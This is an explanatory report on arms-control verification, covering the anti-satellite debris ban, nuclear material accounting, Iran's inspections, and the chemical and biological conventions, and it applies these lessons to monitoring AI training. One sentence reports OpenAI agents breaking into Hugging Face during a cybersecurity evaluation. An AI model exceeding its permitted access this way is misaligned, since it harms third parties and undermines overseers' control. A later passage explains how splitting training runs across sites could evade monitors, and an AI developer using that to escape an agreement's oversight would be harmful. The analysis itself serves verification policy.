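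The memorandum gave several reasons. The target rockets would accelerate downwards, while a real missile accelerates upwards. The laser would turn too slowly to follow most missiles. It would also take at least half an hour to prepare, and its batteries would run for half an hour and then take a day to recharge.

The Soviets could have used radar to check which way the rockets were going, but they would have had to inspect the satellite to check the batteries or know whether engineers could make the laser turn faster. The treaty was supposed to draw the line between research and testing at the point where outsiders could begin to observe the work, but this argument made the line depend on details inside the satellite.

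The Office of Technology Assessment had already noticed the same problem in the SDI programme as a whole. In 1985 it concluded that the programme complied with the treaty under the Defense Department's definitions of the key terms, but might not comply under stricter ones.

Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in 1989, suggested a simpler standard for SDI experiments, whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union doing the same thing. This would not settle what the treaty meant, but Zenith Star would have had trouble meeting it.

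### A ban on debris instead of weapons

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile at an altitude of 864 kilometres. According to Liemer and Chyba, the collision produced more than 2,300 pieces of debris large enough to track and an estimated 150,000 pieces larger than a centimetre. At orbital speed, even a centimetre-wide fragment can wreck a satellite. The test roughly doubled the risk of a potentially catastrophic collision for satellites between 800 and 900 kilometres up. Most of the debris will stay in orbit for decades, and some for centuries.

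Liemer and Chyba proposed a ban on deliberately destroying or damaging any object in space above a set altitude if this creates debris. The agreement would not have to mention anti-satellite weapons, so it would avoid the old problem of telling them apart from peaceful spacecraft. A craft that carries cargo to a space station, for example, needs much the same guidance as one that attacks satellites.

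They suggested an altitude ceiling of 250 to 300 kilometres, based partly on what the United States was already doing. Even a 250-kilometre ceiling would have allowed the US missile-defence intercepts, which took place at about 230 kilometres, and the US shootdown of its own failing satellite, USA-193, at 247 kilometres in February 2008.

A low limit also made physical sense because the thin upper atmosphere slows debris until it falls, and this drag weakens quickly with height. Fragments too small to track fall to Earth in about a month from 300 kilometres and about a year from 400, although the solar cycle can lengthen or shorten these times by a factor of two or three. The International Space Station was orbiting at about 350 kilometres.

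The table applies a 300-kilometre ceiling to several past events that Liemer and Chyba describe.

| Event | Altitude | Result | Under the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Soviet tests, up to 1982, in which the interceptor flew close to its target without exploding | Not given | Interceptor fell back into the atmosphere or blew itself up in a higher orbit | Legal if it fell back, illegal if it blew itself up above the ceiling |
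| American test with a missile fired from an F-15 fighter, 1985 | 525 km | 285 trackable pieces, the last of which came down in 2004 | Illegal |
| China's tests before 2007 | Not given | The weapon hit nothing | Legal |
| China's test of January 2007 | 864 km | More than 2,300 trackable pieces | Illegal |
| American destruction of USA-193, 2008 | 247 km | 99 per cent of the debris expected to come down within a week | Legal |

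The USA-193 case shows a weakness in using altitude as the limit. The collision took place at 247 kilometres, but about two days later half of the tracked pieces were in orbits that peaked above 600 kilometres. Liemer and Chyba suggest also asking states to try to avoid sending fragments into higher orbits. A limit on how long debris stays in orbit would match the purpose of the ban more closely, but a state would then have to predict the result of a collision before causing it.

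### What the ban would leave unmonitored

The proposed ban would let states design anti-satellite weapons, stockpile them and even place them in orbit. It would not cover weapons that disable a satellite without breaking it up. Liemer and Chyba accept these gaps because they think nobody could verify a ban that closed them.

Missile-defence interceptors are the clearest example. Some American ones should be able to reach nearly every satellite in low orbit, and a state might need to change only the software to aim them at satellites. No realistic inspection would detect that change. A ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons would therefore have to cover missile defences, which their owners would refuse, or leave those owners able to break out of the ban quickly.

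The ban would also permit close approaches and deliberate misses, which outsiders may see without knowing what was intended. China is believed to have tested its weapon about once a year from 2004 to 2007, and only the last test hit its target. The earlier tests may have failed or missed as planned, but under a ban on debris, other governments would not need to determine which.

They would still have to decide whether a collision was deliberate. When an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in February 2009, a retired Russian general claimed, without giving evidence, that it had been an American weapons test. Liemer and Chyba think a state is unlikely to succeed in passing off a test as an accident. A navigation error is far more likely to make an interceptor miss than hit, so a state that claimed to have struck its own satellite by mistake would immediately arouse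 suspicion. The launch site and the choice of target would offer further clues.

American radars and telescopes would provide much of the evidence. In 2010 they were tracking more than 14,000 objects larger than ten centimetres. The United States could therefore verify the ban easily, but states with weaker sensors might have to rely partly on American data.

### The American pledge and the UN vote

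In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up to their target without first entering orbit. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

Unlike the ban that Liemer and Chyba proposed, the pledge has no altitude threshold, so it rules out destructive tests even in low orbits where the debris would soon fall. But it also covers only one kind of weapon. A state could keep the pledge and still destroy a satellite with an interceptor that had first gone into orbit, as the early Soviet ones did.

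The pledge also restricts "tests", so the purpose of a strike matters again. The United States has always said that it shot down USA-193 for safety and was not testing a weapon, but the Russian defence ministry was unconvinced. Under a ban on creating debris above a set altitude, the reason for a deliberate strike would not matter.

China and Russia have long preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space. In 2009 they proposed setting verification aside for the time being to reach agreement sooner. Such a treaty would prohibit much more than a ban on debris would, but other states would have little means of checking compliance.

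Neither the American pledge nor the UN resolution is legally binding. Monitoring satellites also lost some legal protection in February 2026, when New START's ban on interfering with them lapsed.

### Does such a ban only stop demonstrations?

A state that has already destroyed a satellite knows that its weapon can work. If a ban stops it from destroying another, it may lose little except the chance to demonstrate the weapon to others.

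This objection is largely right about military capability. Missile owners may lose confidence in weapons they can no longer flight-test, as Potter argued about multiple warheads, but the owner of an anti-satellite weapon could keep practising below the ceiling. Liemer and Chyba note that satellites move more slowly in higher orbits, so a state that can hit one below 300 kilometres would probably be confident of hitting one higher up, if its missile could reach that far. The lower target is no easier to hit, since it moves slightly faster, at about 7.7 kilometres a second at 300 kilometres compared with 7.4 at the height of Fengyun-1C.

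A complete ban on destructive tests would do more to hold back newcomers than a ceiling on test altitude, but it would favour China, Russia and the United States, which had already tested their weapons when Liemer and Chyba wrote. Liemer and Chyba expected newer space powers to reject a complete ban as discriminatory, so they preferred a ceiling that let everyone test at low altitude. The ceiling is easier to accept largely because it does less to stop the weapon from spreading.

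The better argument for the ban is that the tests themselves do lasting damage. A Chinese test in 2007 endangered many countries' satellites, including China's own, and would have done so even if China had then scrapped the weapon. The United States had the most to lose, since it owned about 437 of the nearly 930 satellites operating in 2010.

Liemer and Chyba compare their proposal to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which was partly a response to public fear of radioactive fallout. That treaty moved most nuclear testing underground but did not stop the arms race. Similarly, a ban on debris would probably protect the orbits that everyone uses but leave states free to improve the weapons.

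## How is production verified when a treaty covers it?

A ban on debris does not restrict the factories that make interceptors, but other treaties do cover production. Satellites cannot show what happens inside a factory, so the negotiators of these treaties arranged for inspectors to enter, or at least to be stationed at the gate.

Arms control experts who call production unobservable usually mean that it can't be observed from a distance. A hall full of uranium centrifuges may look like a warehouse from orbit, but an inspector inside can count the machines and sample what they produce. How much an inspector can prove depends on the product. Plutonium is easier to track because it is rare and radioactive, and long-range missiles are hard to remove unnoticed because they are so large. Bacteria are much harder to track because the contents of a single vial can be grown into a tonne.

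### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires focus on uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says this is partly because obtaining enough of either is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

A state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant works. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, since an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring points. The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and periodically measures everything on site. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

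material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and has 540 kg left. According to its records, 550 kg should remain, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. They also wipe walls and equipment with cloths, because handling nuclear material leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The chemistry of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so on several occasions, so it probably had more plutonium than it declared.

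The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested the necessary workshops. The table combines these figures with the detection goals from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

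| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
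| Less enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group proposed the original values for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. At some plants, inspectors could not have met them.

### How an error of 80 kg hides a loss of 8 kg

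The plant in the example handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, which is typical of a large reprocessing plant, where operators extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. If its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors can therefore conclude almost nothing from the missing 10 kg, because measurement error could easily have produced the gap or hidden a theft.

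Suppose that inspectors will accept a false alarm in one year out of 20. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. A real loss then has to be twice as large before they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing it. The agency once used a formula for this:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

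The smallest loss of plutonium that the plant could detect with 95 per cent probability is enough for more than 30 bombs. A thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything. To detect the loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent.

Lyman took the formula from a 1990 paper by the physicist Marvin Miller, who calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the plutonium industry, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

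Balancing the plant's material accounts every month instead of once a year makes a sudden loss easier to detect. The plant would handle about 667 kg in a month, and an uncertainty of 1 per cent is less than 7 kg, so inspectors could probably detect a sudden loss of 22 kg. How much monthly accounting helps detect a thief who takes a little every month depends on the kind of measurement error. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over a year is about 23 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument causes the same error every month, the uncertainty over a year is still 80 kg.

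Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could measure the residue in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so the agency could not rule out that 8 kg had left the plant. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium, and the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and took until November 1996, when the operator said that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

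In 2003, Japan announced that it had found 206 kg less plutonium than expected over the lifetime of its reprocessing plant in Tokai. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kg, explaining that the rest had gone out with waste or decayed into another element. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

The best test of the method was an accidental leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. A pipe next to a tank used to measure incoming material leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Safeguards staff were the first to notice something wrong, in March 2005, before the plant's safety instruments had revealed it. The accounts eventually exposed a loss of more than 20 significant quantities, but months later than the one-month goal for detection.

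There is no evidence that anyone took plutonium for a weapon in any of these cases, but they show that accounting alone cannot rule it out at a large plant. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations poses a different problem, because its normal product cannot be used in a bomb. Lyman is concerned that the owner might rearrange the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium, or send uranium to a secret plant for further enrichment.

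### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. After measuring a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and point a camera at the storeroom. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, they can still rely on the first measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

This works especially well for solid items such as fuel rods. It helps less inside a reprocessing plant, where dissolved plutonium flows through pipes. Cameras cannot reduce the 80 kg error, but they provide separate evidence, because a thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as falsify the accounts.

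The agency's glossary lists some ways a state could cheat. It could replace fuel rods with dummies, overstate how much material it threw away, tamper with the cameras, or borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection. Cameras and seals make borrowing harder because they record what happens between inspections.

A break in monitoring can leave inspectors permanently unsure how much a country has produced. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed under a 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it therefore lost track of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made, and that this knowledge cannot be restored.

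### Finding sites that a state has not declared

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq had not declared this work, and the inspectors' task was to check the declared material.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The equipment enriched uranium using large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

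Iraq's accounts of its nuclear material could be correct and still omit most of its weapons work. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete. This led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt on top of its basic safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places that hold no declared nuclear material, often at a day's notice or less.

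Inspectors still have to know where to go. Baker describes how the agency combines its own limited information with tips from national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies. Governments choose what to pass on, so inspectors may hear more about some countries than others. A state under suspicion can also complain, sometimes sincerely, that inspectors are working for its enemies.

Baker finds no known major failure in countries that accepted both the basic agreement and the protocol. This is encouraging, but the record contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not include an undetected programme. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site. The protocol is also voluntary for most states, so a government that wants to hide something can decline it or stop applying it.

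### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, but it still let inspectors check its declared uranium. Before June 2025 they inspected almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg contained up to 60 per cent uranium-235. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this most sensitive material.

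At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Bomb designers usually want about 90 per cent, but enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes much less work than getting it to 60.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the remaining inspections stopped.

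The agency has since had to watch most of Iran's programme from a distance. Even before the second attack, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran refused the agency's request to go in and check the stock. Analysts could not tell from the pictures alone whether the vehicles were removing uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

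In June 2025, Iran also declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which inspectors have never seen. They were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the 12-Day War* places it inside the Isfahan tunnels. The institute also identifies another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. Both are informed guesses based largely on what analysts can see from outside.

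In its latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the agency said it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. This does not mean it has found a diversion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the only recent inspections the agency could report were at the Bushehr power station, the latest on 12–15 September. Bushehr is probably the least worrying of Iran's large nuclear sites, since it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

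Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the American president threatens to bomb the sites inspectors would visit. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and it objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The International Atomic Energy Agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

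Iran has a real grievance, because other states bombed facilities that were under international inspection. But keeping inspectors out prevents Iran from proving that it still has the uranium and is not using it for weapons. The longer inspectors are kept out, the harder it will be for them to account for the uranium again, because they will have to work out what the bombing destroyed as well as what Iran moved.

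The agency has suggested that Iran take "gradual measures" towards letting inspectors return. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran says it will resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allow.

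### Weapon design without nuclear material

A team can do much of the design work for a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The work requires computers, conventional explosives, fast cameras and a metal workshop, all of which have other uses. The agency's methods and most of its legal powers concern nuclear material, so they do not easily cover this work.

In Iraq, inspectors learned more about weapon design from paper records than from radiation detectors. In a Baghdad office building in September 1991, they found documents that described the bomb project, including the role of a complex called al-Atheer. Iraqi forces surrounded the team in a car park for four days to get the papers back.

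Iran's military site at Parchin shows how little evidence may be left if inspectors arrive late. The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon there, and in early 2012 it asked for access to a particular building. Iran did not allow a visit until September 2015, after it had demolished nearby structures and moved a lot of soil. Samples from the building contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything.

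The 2015 nuclear deal banned Iran from some kinds of design work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions, but it set out no special procedure for checking computers. Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments think Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

The gap would matter more after disarmament, because a state that gave up its weapons would keep the knowledge of how to make them and perhaps the laboratories. In a chapter of *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, edited by Göttsche and Glaser, Moritz Kütt suggests that inspectors could confirm that weapons laboratories and factories had closed or switched to civilian work. He thinks the methods need much more research, and proposes practising them on sites that have already shut down.

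### The proposed ban on making fissile material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop the five nuclear powers it recognises from making more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty that would ban this production everywhere. Governments expected to negotiate it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, but more than 30 years later they have not agreed on one. Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent. It argues that a ban on new production that ignored existing stocks would lock in India's advantage.

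The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer make fissile material for weapons, but none of them accepts inspections that would fully verify this. *Fissile Materials* (1999) proposed that the four states declare which facilities contain such material and gradually accept the same safeguards on civilian plants as other states. Submarines make verification harder because some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and even non-nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from normal safeguards while they use it to power submarines.

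Checking that a known enrichment plant has stopped would be fairly easy. Verifying existing stocks would be much harder, because the nuclear powers built them up for decades without international monitoring. Sharon Squassoni and Malte Göttsche, in the volume by Göttsche and Glaser, think the agency's present tools are not enough. Inspectors would need to reconstruct past production from old records and physical traces in the plants, a method called "nuclear archaeology". If a state had made 100 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors could reconstruct the total to within 1 per cent, their estimate could still be off by a tonne, or 125 significant quantities. A treaty that banned only new production could avoid much of this problem, but it would leave the old stocks available for weapons, as Pakistan complains.

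### Guarding the gate at Votkinsk and Magna

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each side checked a factory more simply, by posting inspectors outside it. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the Votkinsk missile plant, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors beside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They began work in the summer of 1988. They could check what came out of the plants but had no right to roam inside.

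Votkinsk needed this because it still made a legal missile, the long-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. A satellite image would have shown only a long canister on a railway wagon. At the gate, inspectors could measure and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also look inside up to eight canisters a year, and the Americans installed an X-ray machine that could examine part of a missile inside its closed canister.

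The scanner caused one of the INF Treaty's sharper disputes. In March 1990 the Soviet Union shipped missiles from the Votkinsk plant without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the equipment, but they settled the dispute soon afterwards. The INF inspections lasted until 2001, and American inspectors stayed at the plant's gate under START until that treaty expired in December 2009. New START did not continue the arrangement.

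Inspectors at the gate learned how many missiles left the plant and roughly what kind they were, but very little about how workers made them. That limit probably helps explain why Moscow tolerated the inspections at Votkinsk for about 21 years. The method suits a bulky product that only a few factories can make, and it cannot detect a missile from a secret factory. It would be much harder to apply to warheads, since one could leave in a small lorry. Inspectors would want to check many more vehicles with radiation detectors, and the host would worry about what the readings revealed. Irmgard Niemeyer and Alexander Glaser nevertheless think that monitoring a site's perimeter could replace some inspections inside it, at least for states reluctant to admit foreigners.

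### Chemical weapons: routine visits and an unused power

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses three lists of chemicals to cover a civilian industry far larger than nuclear power. The strictest list includes the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. States may keep only small amounts of it, for purposes such as research. The second list includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be made into mustard gas. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in large quantities to make plastics.

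States declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above certain amounts, and many other chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these plants each year to check that their equipment and records match the declarations. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to track every kilogram. OPCW inspectors also watched the destruction of declared weapons, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent in all, which finished in July 2023.

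For undeclared sites, the convention has an unusually strong tool called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms to open, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them past the perimeter. During that time, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, much as their counterparts did at Votkinsk.

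In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state asked for a challenge inspection. Syria's record makes it hard to believe that the threat of one was enough to deter cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW began to receive information about more than 100 possible chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 that the old government had declared.

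A government that accuses another risks having inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. These risks are probably a better explanation than a lack of suspicions for why governments have not used their power to demand inspections. After decades without use, the power may also be harder to invoke, because the first request would look like an extreme step.

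### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system or standing inspectorate. In April 2026 it had 189 members, and their main exchange of information was still a voluntary yearly declaration about civilian biological work, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto.

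The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but foreign scientists argued about the cause until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

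The best information about Biopreparat came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had thought. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and gave peaceful explanations for what they saw. The visitors left more suspicious but without an admission.

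Inspectors learn less from access to biological sites because military and civilian work can look the same even in person. A steel tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Comparing what enters and leaves a plant, as nuclear inspectors do, would also reveal little. That method works for plutonium because a plant cannot extract more than the fuel contained, but a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. Inspectors have to look for less direct signs, such as a plant with far more capacity than its products need or unexplained equipment for drying germs into a fine powder.

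In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheater and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of research on defences against germ weapons. That September the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study it. Other states might have seen building the copy as a violation.

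The United States was probably right that the protocol would not have detected a programme like Biopreparat, which could have declared its plants as vaccine factories. But the supporters' case did not depend on catching every cheater. A cheater that had to declare a plant, explain its size and risk a visit would have had more lies to keep consistent. Governments still find nuclear accounting useful, although at a large plant it cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. The objection that visits could expose secrets was harder to answer, because biotechnology is widely used in civilian industry and hard to distinguish from weapons work.

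Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to discuss verification and other ways of strengthening the convention, and gave it until the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI-based verification system. Neither had led to a binding system by April 2026. The scope of new measures was still under debate in late November, when Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that they should cover threats to agriculture as well as people.

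Meanwhile, accusations go unresolved. On 9 April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States and its allies were breaking the convention through a network of more than 300 laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. He offered no supporting documents. The convention has no inspectors to visit the laboratories and report what they find.

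## Which parts of AI development can outsiders see?

Data centres that train large AI models are much easier to find than vaccine plants, because their chips fill big buildings and use as much electricity as a town. As with a vaccine plant, though, outsiders can't tell from the building what is being made inside. An evaluation, the nearest equivalent of a weapons test, can run on a few of those chips without anyone outside noticing. Missile treaties relied on the opposite situation, in which tests were visible in the open sky and production was hidden inside factories.

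### From chip factory to finished model

| Stage | Physical trace | Who could detect it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Large factories, specialised machinery, shipments | Satellites, suppliers, customs officers | Where each chip ends up |
| Data-centre construction | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines or generators | Satellites, electricity companies, planning officials | Who will use the chips, and for what |
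| Training | Electricity use, waste heat, heavy data traffic between chips | Electricity companies and the site's operator; satellites may show that a site is running | Which model is in training, and how much compute it has used |
| Evaluation | Nothing that stands out from other computing | The developer's staff and any testers it invites | That the test took place, and its result |
| Copying | A file transfer or a storage device | The owner's network monitors, perhaps foreign spies | How many copies exist, and where |
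| Inference | Much the same as training, plus customer traffic if the service is public | Customers, electricity companies, the site's operator | What the owner does with the model in private |

Chip factories are probably the easiest stage to watch. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the supply chain for advanced chips as concentrated and often brittle. Finished chips are harder to follow because they are small and valuable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions smuggling as one way to get American chips to China. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty, since a plutonium plant is much easier to spot than a few kilograms of plutonium.

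Data centres are also conspicuous, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips. They say inspectors would have to account for the use of known data centres and, separately, establish that nobody had a hidden one or a large number of chips scattered across smaller sites.

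The public usually learns about a training run from the company that carries it out. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. A blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Four days later the company published charts that included unreleased models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A foreign intelligence service may have known about these models already, but satellite pictures alone could not have revealed them.

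Evaluations are even harder to see, because the chips do much the same work as when they answer customers and the amount of compute is fairly small. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, and that figure includes other safety research as well as evaluations. Someone reading the site's electricity meter would have little chance of picking out one test.

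Outsiders therefore depend on companies to give them access. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from what METR published.

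Outsiders can also learn of an evaluation when it goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's AI safety law did not cover the break-in (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### How big is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP?

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, using Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so each one delivers about 40 per cent of its advertised peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

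number of chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs roughly 40 megawatts.

This is a lot of electricity for one building, but a modern AI data centre can use much more. *The Anthropic trajectory* (2026), a blog post, puts a site called Colossus 1 at more than 300 megawatts and 222,000 chips. The run in the example would occupy about an eighth of that site. If the developer used every chip there, and each ran as fast as those in the example, the run would take 13 days.

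A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. A slower run is therefore easier to hide, although a state that breaks an agreement to get ahead may not want to wait.

A developer could also divide the run among several sites so that no single site would look large enough to matter. The chips would have to exchange data over longer distances, which tends to slow the work and creates network traffic that someone might notice. War on the Rocks calls dividing a run this way an accounting and attribution problem, because monitors might know about every site and still not realise that several companies or countries were contributing to one run.

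### What the building does not show

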